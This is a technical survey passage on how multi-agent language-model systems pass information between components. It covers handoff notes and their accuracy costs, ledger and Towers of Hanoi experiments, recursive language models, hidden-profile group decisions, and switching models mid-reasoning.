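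*TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested systems on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the proofs, and an external verifier accepted or rejected them. The benchmark compared systems that broke each problem into parts with one that discussed it as a whole, using the same number of calls. The undivided system solved 15.1% of the problems in one run, and the systems that divided them solved between 18.1% and 19.3%.

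The systems that divided problems also used far more tokens. In one of them, agents planned the division themselves. In a sample of ten problems, this system read about 60.4 million tokens per problem and wrote 9.0 million. It solved 72 problems in one run. Five runs of the undivided system read about the same amount, wrote 5.0 million tokens, and solved 84 problems at least once. The verifier identifies successful proofs, so a developer can keep the one that passes.

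The system that solved the most problems in a single run, 77, searched among possible ways to divide a problem. It read slightly more tokens than two undivided runs would and wrote about as many as four. *TCSAlgBench* gives results only for one undivided run, which solved 60 problems, and for five, which solved 84, so repeated attempts using the same number of tokens as the system might solve more or fewer than 77.

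## Summaries at a handoff

A model that stops before the work is finished usually writes a note for its successor, because passing on the full history would give the successor an equally long context. The successor starts with a short context, in which models tend to make fewer mistakes, but it lacks whatever the note omits. The handoff can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which effect is larger.

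### How accuracy falls as the context grows

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the input stayed within the length each model is supposed to handle and the models could retrieve every relevant fact. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when the relevant evidence was placed right before the question, so trouble finding the evidence doesn't explain the drop.

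How much a model's performance drops as its input gets longer depends on the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5 inputs of increasing length in *Recursive Language Models*. It could still find a single phrase in a very long text, but it scored 44% with 131,000 tokens on OOLONG, a benchmark that requires labelling nearly every line of the input and combining the labels. On a variant in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of lines, it scored 0.1% with only 32,000 tokens.

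The measured effect of extra text also depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, 100 arithmetic problems, twice each, preceded by varying amounts of irrelevant prose. The model got the number wrong 5.5% of the time with no extra prose and 6.0% with about 63,000 tokens of it. But the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The number was correct in 47 of those 51 responses, though a program that looks for the answer line would have rejected all 51.

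All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less accuracy over the same lengths.

### When a handoff pays

Anchan and Sen built a model of this trade. A task is a chain of *L* steps and succeeds only if every step does. If a step fails with probability ε, its *log-loss* is

*g* = −ln(1 − ε)

Adding log-losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of success. The unit is the *nat*. A small log-loss is close to the failure probability, so 0.02 nats means a failure rate of about 2%.

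In the simplest version, log-loss rises in a straight line with the number of tokens in the context, *c*:

*g*(*c*) = *g*₀ + λ*c*

The slope λ is the extra log-loss per token. The task statement is *c*₀ tokens long and every step adds *k* more, so a single agent has *c*₀ + *kt* tokens in its context at step *t*. In the divided system, a new agent handles each step after the first, and its context contains the task statement, a note of *s* tokens and the *k* tokens of its own step.

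The *handoff tax*, *h*, is the extra log-loss from working with a note instead of the full history, with context length held equal. It therefore excludes the benefit of a shorter context, which λ already covers.

At step *t*, the single agent carries *k*(*t* − 1) tokens of earlier work, while a fresh agent carries only the *s* tokens of the note. The single agent's log-loss is higher by λ(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*). Adding this up over steps 2 to *L* and subtracting *h* for each of the *L* − 1 handoffs gives the total advantage of dividing the task:

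(*L* − 1)(½λ*kL* − λ*s* − *h*)

This is positive when *L* is greater than 2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*). The shortest task for which division pays therefore has

*L*\* = ⌊2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*)⌋ + 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the minimum is two steps.

Suppose an agent works through a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds *k* = 400 tokens, a note takes *s* = 300 tokens, λ is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02. Then λ*k* is 0.002 and λ*s* is 0.0015, so the formula gives 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5, and dividing the work is better for ledgers of 22 or more transactions.

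But a handoff after every transaction is wasteful. If each agent takes *m* steps, the handoff costs *h*/*m* per step, and the growth of the agent's own context costs about λ*km*/2 per step. The sum is smallest when

*m* = √(2*h*/(λ*k*))

which is about 4.5 in the example. Agents that take five transactions each already beat the single agent at 8 transactions. With *g*₀ = 0.002 and a task statement of 1,000 tokens, the single agent would complete a ledger of 100 transactions only 0.002% of the time, compared with 5% for agents that take one transaction each and 16% for agents that take five. Anchan and Sen chose these parameters as plausible illustrations, not measurements.

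If λ is zero, the single agent never does worse, which agrees with the proofs by Tran and Kiela and by Ao and colleagues. A positive λ could help explain why the expert-designed pipeline of Jwalapuram and colleagues did so well with long price tables. Tran and Kiela simulated a bad context by corrupting the model's reasoning, whereas here growth alone makes the context worse.

A single agent can also replace its long history with a summary and carry on, a practice called *compaction*. This has the same benefit as handing a summary to a second agent, a shorter context, and it loses information in the same way. The loss therefore comes from summarizing, whether or not the system divides the work among agents.

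### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model by having gpt-oss-20b work through computer-generated ledgers. Most transactions only require adding or subtracting an amount, but some refer back to earlier ones. For example, a release returns money put on hold three to twelve transactions earlier but gives only the hold's reference number. Filler text brought each transaction to about 400 tokens.

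The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one growing conversation. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions, then wrote a note with the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems received the same 100 ledgers at each length.

| Transactions | Handoffs | Single agent: final balance right | Divided system: final balance right | Single agent: tokens generated | Divided system: tokens generated |
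|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 9 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 19 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The divided system did better at every length. Its lead at 20 transactions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but its leads at the other two lengths were clearer. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. The rise was much steeper than with irrelevant prose, probably because these steps depend on what came before.

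To measure how continuing a conversation affected errors, the researchers had the model process twelve transactions from each of 100 other ledgers. It then processed the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Excluding percentage fees, which depend on the running balance, it failed on 5.2% of steps when it continued the conversation and 2.0% when it started from a note of the standard length.

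So the note did better than the full history. To isolate the tax, the researchers added back the benefit they expected from the shorter context, 0.172 nats over the five transactions. The estimated tax was then 0.077 nats for notes averaging 137 tokens, 0.036 for the standard notes, which averaged 183, and 0.015 for notes averaging 255.

The decline is to be expected if longer notes omit less. However, the 95% interval for the standard notes runs from −0.10 to 0.18 nats, so the experiment doesn't establish that handing over a note did any harm. A negative tax would mean that the note helps even apart from its length, perhaps because it puts the relevant facts in order.

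It also doesn't rule out that the notes reduced accuracy. A penalty of 0.18 nats per handoff would lower the chance of success by 16% each time. The true penalty is probably smaller, because nineteen such handoffs would alone reduce the chance of success to about 3% if failures are independent, and the divided system got 10% of the longest ledgers right.

The experiment also didn't test the crossover. The measured curve and tax put it at 10 transactions, with an interval from 6 to 27, but the shortest ledgers had 20. The model did predict each system's success rate to within 9 percentage points, where success meant getting every step except the fees right and carrying the balance forward unchanged.

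Both systems could generate up to 512 tokens per transaction, but the divided system could also write notes of up to 600 tokens each. At 20 transactions, it therefore generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. A larger allowance would probably not have helped the single agent much at that length, since it used only about 40 tokens per transaction. But the single agent never did the useful work of listing the open holds and recent transactions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes a similar remedy for long inputs, in which the model recites the relevant evidence before solving the problem. A fairer comparison would have the single agent write the same notes while keeping its history.

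The single agent had the larger budget if the budget also counts the tokens a model reads. At 100 transactions, it processed 2.0 million prompt tokens per ledger because it reread its growing history at every step, while the divided system processed 0.2 million.

### Errors that pass from note to note

Errors in the notes become more likely as the chain of handoffs gets longer. Anchan and Sen checked 100 standard notes, and 99 correctly stated the balance that the writer had last reported. At that rate, a balance would pass through nineteen handoffs unchanged 83% of the time, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single failure.

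More often, a note accurately recorded a balance that was already wrong. Each fee is a percentage of the current balance, so a wrong balance leads to a wrong fee. In the divided system, the share of wrong fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although the agents' contexts were no longer than before. When the preceding balance was correct, agents got 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late ones wrong, about 5.5% in both cases. When it was wrong, they got 283 of 340 late fees wrong.

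So the agents became no worse at calculating fees as the chain grew. One mistake was enough to make most of the later fees wrong, and the next agent couldn't recompute the balance because its note covered only the last twelve transactions. The ledger notes mostly preserved false information, whereas the relay that Ao and colleagues tested lost information that every component needed. Its later components never saw the question, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

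### Passing on the complete state

For some tasks, a short description contains everything the next component needs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses one such task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than about six disks.

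Each call to GPT-4.1 mini made one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and the model replied with its move and the resulting position. The next call started from that position. The only earlier move a call needed was the last one, so a short text could hold everything that had to be passed on.

To catch errors, the software sampled several answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model makes a mistake in 1 of 1,000 answers, always the same mistake. On each move, the probability that the mistake gets three votes ahead first is about (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion, and the software solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. With a lead of only two votes, the probability rises to about one in a million, and the software solves the puzzle only 35% of the time.

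The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Such answers tended to contain the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a mistake that most samples share. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed the puzzle without an error.

This is a strong counterexample to the idea that something is lost every time text crosses a boundary. As Anchan and Sen point out, a chain of a million steps can succeed only if the loss per handoff is on the order of a millionth of a nat or less. Even a loss of 0.00001 nats per handoff would leave a 0.003% chance of success. Voting on the new position as well as the move helped keep the loss low, because the vote could then also correct mistakes in the message.

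The task was unusually favourable, though. Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. In most work, nobody knows beforehand which details a later step will need, so it's hard to tell whether a note is complete. The result also doesn't show that several agents work better than one, since a single model that clears its context after every move would be the same system.

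### Why stronger models gain less from short notes

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, studied more varied tasks. They express the gain from replacing a sender's full context *M* with a note *m* as

gain = H(*M*|*m*) − βΔ

H(*M*|*m*) is the amount of information in the context that the note leaves out, and Δ is the part of it that the next worker needs. The factor β is larger for more capable models. A note helps if the benefit of removing clutter exceeds the weighted loss of useful information.

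The formula is better for reasoning than for calculating. It counts every omitted bit as a benefit, even if that bit wouldn't have confused anyone. The researchers didn't measure β, and they used the structure of each benchmark's tasks to judge how hard its notes would be to write.

Their experiments compared two systems that divide a task into the same subtasks. The first is a single agent that works through the subtasks and can see its full history. The second gives each subtask to a separate worker, which sees only that subtask and whatever the previous worker passes on. The table gives the second system's lead over the first in percentage points. TravelPlanner appears twice because it has separate scores for whether an itinerary is sensible and whether it meets the customer's requirements.

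| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts) | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, customer's requirements | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

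The strongest model gained little anywhere and lost heavily on the customer's requirements. Yu and colleagues explain that a strong model can find what it needs in a cluttered history, so removing the clutter prevents few errors. But even a strong model can't recover a fact that the note leaves out. Weaker models can benefit more from a short context and often couldn't have used the missing fact anyway. With its full history, Qwen2.5-7B didn't meet all the requirements for any of the 180 trips, so the note couldn't lower its score on that measure.

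The strongest model already succeeded on 91.0% of ALFWorld tasks with its full history, so it had little room to improve, which explains part of the pattern. Several differences are also tiny, such as the 1.4 points on WorkBench, which amount to 3 tasks out of 210.

Imposing the subtasks on a single agent can also lower its score, which makes the separate workers look better by comparison. An ordinary single agent that organised the work itself scored 67.9% on ALFWorld with the weakest model, the same as the workers, so their 19-point lead disappears. With the strongest model, the ordinary agent scored 99.3% and the workers 93.3%. The workers kept a 2.6-point lead on WideSearch, where they search independently and exchange no notes.

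The researchers also deliberately removed useful facts from the notes. In ALFWorld, one worker locates an object and another uses it. When the notes left out the object's location, the success rate fell by 1.5 points for each of the two weaker models and by 5.2 points for the strongest. These losses are small for such a central fact, perhaps because the second worker could search for the object on its own.

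One trip shows why the strongest model did so badly on the customer's requirements. The customer had a budget of $1,400. The model stayed within it when it could see its full history, but the separate workers produced an itinerary that cost $1,599. The developers' code had not given any of the workers the budget. Text could easily have conveyed this number, so at least some of the 23-point deficit reflects what the developers chose to pass on.

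A case from WorkBench is closer to a real loss of information at a handoff. A request dated Thursday 30 November was to create a task due "next Friday", which meant 8 December according to the benchmark. The worker that read the request misread the date and wrote 1 December in a form for the worker that created the task. The second worker had no chance to notice the error, because the form had no field for the original phrase and its instructions were to trust the form. When the same model could see the full history, it chose the right date. A note that includes the evidence along with the conclusion would avoid this problem.

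### Keeping the full record within reach

A developer can also let the next component look up what a note leaves out. In a *recursive language model*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, the software stores the whole input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model little more than the input's length and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to search the text, split it and call a language model on each piece. It can print passages only up to a limit, so its own context stays short while the full text remains available.

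The table compares this with giving the model the whole input and with compaction. CodeQA consists of questions about large collections of program files. The BrowseComp-Plus inputs are 6 to 11 million tokens long and don't fit into either model's context, which explains the zeros.

| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole input | 24.0% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
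| GPT-5, compaction | 58.0% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5, recursive | 62.0% | 91.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder, whole input | 20.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, compaction | 50.0% | 38.0% | 44.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder, recursive | 56.0% | 44.7% | 48.0% | 23.1% |

The GPT-5 comparison is unfair to compaction, because compaction used the much smaller GPT-5 nano for its summaries to save money, while the recursive system used GPT-5 mini for its extra calls. This substitution applied only to the GPT-5 experiments. With Qwen3-Coder, the recursive system led compaction by four to seven points on the first three benchmarks.

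The gap is far larger on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, so a summary can't safely leave out many entries. Access to the text explains only part of the recursive system's advantage there. GPT-5 scored 43.9% when it could run code on the stored input without calling another model, so much of the gain came from being able to program the comparisons.

Access to the record alone was enough on the other long inputs. With GPT-5 and the input in a file, the coding assistant OpenCode scored 94.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 64.0% on CodeQA, slightly more than the recursive system. A developer can therefore avoid much of the loss from a short note by giving the next component both the note and the file it summarizes.

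Cutting up the input can still hurt a model that reads long texts well. Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with 20 questions per condition in *Think, But Don't Overthink*. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, scored 86.6% on OOLONG when it read the input directly and 60.0% as a recursive model. DeepSeek v3.2 appeared to improve from 0% to 42.1%. However, it had found the answers when reading directly and lost the points because it gave long explanations instead of using the required format.

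Formatting also accounts for some of Kimi's losses, since it often returned program code instead of the answer. The recursive method itself causes these errors, not missing information. When they read a long text directly, both models found a single phrase in it every time. With the recursive method, DeepSeek found it 85% of the time and Kimi 90%. When DeepSeek used a second level of recursion and was asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training, instead of the ones in the text.

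## When each component holds different information

In a handoff, the model that writes the note has seen everything the note should cover, but when a system splits information among its components, none of them ever has the full record. Voting among independent answers doesn't help, because each component alone could only guess. The natural baseline is a single model that receives all the evidence.

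In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen divide successful communication into three requirements. The message format must be able to carry the facts the decision depends on, the sender must select those facts, and the receiver must use them correctly. In their synthetic tasks, they recorded which facts reached the final reader, so they could tell which requirement had failed.

### Two correct reports that reveal nothing

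Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely in each case. Whichever type it sees, each agent can correctly report only a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. Someone who reads both estimates knows no more than before, but would know whether the delivery matched if the agents had reported the connector types instead.

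Chu and Shen call the cost of sending probabilities instead of evidence the reporting loss:

I(Y;U|S,P\*) = H(Y|S,P\*) − H(Y|S,U)

Y is the outcome, U is all the private evidence, S is what every agent knows, P\* is the set of exact probabilities the agents report, and H is the uncertainty that remains. Ao and colleagues derived this formula for the loss caused by a message, and here it is applied to probability reports. In the connector example, the reports leave the outcome at 50:50, an uncertainty of log 2 nats, and the evidence leaves none. The loss is therefore log 2 nats (about 0.693), or one bit.

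In a fuller version of the task, the product must also meet the order's requirements for capacity and operating temperature. Software that combined the agents' probabilities was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the forwarded specifications was right in all 60. The two Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications. A better way of combining the probabilities would hardly have helped, because the connector types can't be inferred from them. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time, about as often as the software was.

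Probabilities are enough when each piece of evidence is informative by itself and the pieces err independently. Suppose three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70% of the time. They all also know that an inspection, which is right 75% of the time, found a machine faulty. If faults and non-faults were equally likely beforehand, the inspection makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Each sensor reading then multiplies or divides those odds by 7/3. Two agents' sensors indicate a fault, so they each report odds of 7 to 1. The third agent's sensor indicates no fault, so it reports 9 to 7. Multiplying the three reports gives 63 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice to remove the two extra counts gives 7 to 1, which is what someone with all the readings would calculate.

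Chu and Shen also mixed the two kinds of evidence in nine proportions. With the larger Qwen model, the measured loss was always within 0.020 nats of the formula's prediction. The smaller model deviated more because it made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

The probabilities in Ao and colleagues' relay avoided this loss, because the component that first reported them had read the whole question.

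### Probabilities over several rounds

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe a task in which agents can pool everything they know by exchanging probabilities repeatedly. In a small example, Alice knows *b*₁ and *b*₃ and Bob knows *b*₂, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The probability that the answer is yes is

0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

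Suppose *b*₁ and *b*₃ are +1 and *b*₂ is −1. Alice doesn't know *b*₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her, and she reports 70%. Bob infers that *b*₁ is +1, adds the second term and reports 55%. Alice can now infer *b*₂ and reports 45%, which is correct. If they had shared only their preferred answers, both would have kept saying yes. Over all cases, sharing only preferred answers leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

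This works because the facts behind each number can be worked out from it. More rounds wouldn't help with the connectors, where every report is 50%. The numbers also have to be accurate. Shi and colleagues had pretrained language models with different views of a maze choose moves together. The models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than a single proposed move, but performance improved consistently once they corrected the systematic bias in the reports.

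### Asking before answering

Even when the format can carry the facts, the sender has to know which ones matter. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has an error code and the other has a manual that lists, for 16 or 64 codes, whether the machine needs service. The agents could deliver at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, it could fit only seven, and these included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The final reader got 74 answers right, many of them by guessing. When the other agent sent the code first, the reply could be just the entry needed, and all 100 answers were right. All 100 were also right with one-way messages when both agents knew the code from the start.

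Communication theory predicts that asking for specific information takes fewer bits. Suppose one component holds a manual with 64 one-bit entries, and another holds the code for the entry it needs. If the manual's holder doesn't know the code, it has to send on the order of 64 bits to answer reliably. If the other component sends the code first, the exchange takes six bits for the code and one for the reply.

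But 64 bits would fit easily in 64 tokens. The one-way messages ran out of room only because each entry repeated its code, as in "E017=1", which took about seven tokens. A hexadecimal digit can represent four yes-or-no entries, so 16 digits cover the whole manual if both sides know the order of the codes. In this form, the complete table and the error code took 28 to 33 tokens, compared with 460 for the labelled entries. The sender no longer had to choose which entries to send, so asking first had no advantage, and both methods answered all 50 sampled cases correctly.

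Compact messages can be harder to read, though. With 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the larger Qwen model still received the complete table but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. With the same prompt and up to 32,768 reasoning tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. Missing information therefore can't explain the errors, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

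Asking first also answered all 25, with 28 delivered tokens per case. But it used about 42,600 tokens of computation per case, eight times as many as the one-way message with the small reasoning allowance, because each of its three calls had to read and reason separately. Even a reader that used all of the larger allowance would have needed fewer tokens of computation. A comparison that counts only delivered tokens can therefore favour the method that uses more computation.

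Exchanges can also fail because an agent doesn't request the information it needs. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, mostly by sending a valid but empty message. It answered 35 cases correctly, two fewer than with one-way messages. It was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader.

### Facts that nobody mentions

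Outside such tasks, agents usually have no indication that another agent has information they need. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this situation with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. It builds on the *hidden profile*, a type of social psychology experiment in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and the facts that only one member has reveal the right one.

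In one task, four village leaders have to choose an evacuation route. They all know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

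Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's groups did best, but their score of 67.1% was still 31 points below the model's score with full information. A lack of computation doesn't explain the gap, because the groups could generate far more text than a single agent needs for one decision. A lack of skill doesn't explain it either, because the members of each group were copies of one model.

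To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed how groups communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| What agents did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussed, with a summary by another agent each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Shared facts and objections, then decided | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Disclosed everything they knew before discussing | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the third condition, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent summarized the strongest evidence and voted. All four conditions used text, so GPT-4.1's 3.7% reflects what its agents wrote rather than a limit on what text can convey.

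The original instructions may have encouraged that choice, because they told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. But in the evacuation task each agent had only one private fact to mention, and longer discussions didn't solve the problem. With GPT-4.1 on three tasks, accuracy was between 10.8% and 23.3% for discussions of 5 to 20 rounds, compared with 73.3% for a single agent with all the facts. Telling the agents to share all their information raised the group's accuracy to 46.7%.

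People have the same difficulty. According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis of hidden-profile studies found that groups spent much more of their discussion on common information than on unique information. When Li and colleagues gave the same three tasks to groups of four people, accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

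HiddenBench was designed to be hard for groups, so its scores don't show how much an ordinary team loses. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those on which its agents did well when given all the facts and badly when given only their own share. In everyday work, the facts that everyone has often point to the right answer.

### When the discussion is worse than no notes

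In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with three other models. They gave the transcript of each discussion to a separate copy of the model, which made the decision. For comparison, the copy also decided without any notes and with all the facts.

| Model | Transcript | No notes | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1% | 33.8% | 70.3% |
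| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.6% | 35.9% | 89.7% |

The transcripts did more harm than good, at least for Qwen and DeepSeek, because they mostly repeated the misleading shared facts. A text-matching search of DeepSeek's discussions found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed paraphrases.

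Telling agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised Llama's score with the transcript by 30.8 points to about 65%, as high as its score with all the facts. The same change made no detectable difference for Qwen, so wording that fixes the problem for one model may not fix it for another.

A reader may also misjudge the facts it receives. Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decisions with twelve facts each and varied which facts all four agents held and which only one did. In the hidden-profile arrangement, a reader with all twelve facts chose correctly only 54% of the time with Qwen and 56% with Llama. Each fact carried a label naming the agents who had stated it. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 14 points for Qwen and 13 for Llama, and raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 72.8% to 97.2%. The models had treated a fact as stronger evidence when more agents stated it, even though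 the researchers had assigned the same fact to all of them.

The score with full information is therefore not always the highest possible. When the software kept the facts that the fewest agents had stated and dropped most of the rest, Qwen and Llama both reached about 97%. But scores under the same rule were only 18% to 40% when the private facts were the misleading ones, so choosing such a rule safely requires knowing in advance which agents hold the useful evidence.

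### Algorithms and real documents

The difficulty in the tests so far was mostly in choosing and weighing facts. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the input of each of 30 algorithmic tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. With GPT-OSS-120B, even two agents had a success rate 15% to 49% lower than one agent with the whole input, depending on the type of task.

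Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. Their main evidence is that many answers were nearly right. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% on a measure that accepts close answers and 62.0% on one that requires exact answers. But an agent that never received part of the data can also come close, for example by reporting the second-highest number as the maximum. To tell whether agents lacked data or failed to combine it, one would have to check which data each agent had received, as Chu and Shen did.

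*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on questions based on contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. Each agent received one fact from a minimal set that was enough to answer the question. A coordinator questioned the agents one at a time and made the decision. Across eight models, these teams succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model given all the same facts, even though no agent had to search for its fact.

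Success fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in the source documents themselves. The comparison doesn't show that dividing the information caused this second drop, because it didn't include one model searching all the documents alone. Such a model might have missed some of the same facts.

Park and colleagues also trained agents by rewarding only the quality of the team's final decision. Decisions improved, and teams with a coordinator developed a compact routine for collecting every agent's information. In teams without a coordinator, more agents took part in the discussion, which brought out more of the necessary facts on the validation questions about company filings, but not on a second set of financial questions held out of training.

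## One model continuing another model's reasoning

A system can pass one model's unfinished reasoning to a model with different weights. In most experiments on this, one model is stronger than the other. These experiments test whether the reasoning remains usable after the transfer, not whether two specialists can combine their skills.

### Separating the boundary from the models' strengths

In the basic experiment, model A reasons up to a cut point and model B continues from the text. B may do better than it does alone only because A made a better start than B would have, and the pair may do worse than A alone only because B is worse at finishing. The experiment also needs a run in which A continues its own text from the same cut, because the interruption itself may do harm.

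Isolating the boundary takes four runs, in which each model finishes both its own text and the other's. If *s*(A→B) is the accuracy when A starts and B finishes, the loss per switch is

½[*s*(A→A) + *s*(B→B) − *s*(A→B) − *s*(B→A)]

Each model starts once and finishes once on each side of the subtraction, so differences in the models' strength cancel if the starter's and finisher's contributions add together.

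*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) tests the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it trained further on its own output. Working alone, the original scored 34.2% and the trained version scored 70.2%. When the trained version started and the original finished, the score was 58.1%, about 24 points above the original alone and 12 points below the trained version alone. The reverse order scored 41.5%. On average, the scores with a switch between models were 2.4 points lower than the scores without one.

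Even that loss depends on assuming that the two models' strengths add. The trained model raised accuracy by about 21% in relative terms when it finished the reasoning, whichever model had started it, so there is no loss if the strengths multiply. Sampling settings mattered far more: the original model scored 72.5% when it continued the trained version's text with less random sampling.

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with nine models from several companies. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. The baseline was a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply. In the CoQA benchmark, the user asks a series of questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds instructions, such as a required keyword,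 and the last reply has to satisfy all of them.

The switch made a statistically significant difference for 16 of the 72 ordered pairs on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance would produce about four on each. The differences went in both directions. GPT-5-nano's success rate on Multi-IF was 13 points higher after Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies than after its own, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 6 points lower after GPT-5 mini's.

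Averaging over all 72 pairs cancels differences in model strength, as the formula does for two models. Scores rose by an average of 0.4 points on CoQA and 2.0 on Multi-IF, so these tests show no general loss from switching. Nearly all of the Multi-IF gain came from two receivers, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the replies were short and the models ran with little reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about long derivations.

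### Cut points and model families

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut solutions to 5,000 maths problems at three points and had smaller models finish them. They chose each point by how much of the first model's total uncertainty about its own words had built up by then. Working alone, the two models that started the solutions scored 68.1% (Gemma 3 4B) and 60.8% (Llama 3.1 70B), and the two that finished them scored 36.3% (Gemma 3 1B) and 47.8% (Llama 3.1 8B).

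| Starter | Finisher | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | Gemma 1B | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 4B | Llama 8B | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama 70B | Gemma 1B | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Every pair did better with later cuts, as expected when the better model writes more of the reasoning. Lu and colleagues also conclude that models continue reasoning from their own family more reliably. But Llama 8B finished better than Gemma 1B whichever model had started, so part of the apparent family effect comes from the finisher's strength. Applying the formula to families instead of models removes the difference in finishers' strength. Sharing a family then added about 2 points at the two earlier cuts and nothing at the last one.

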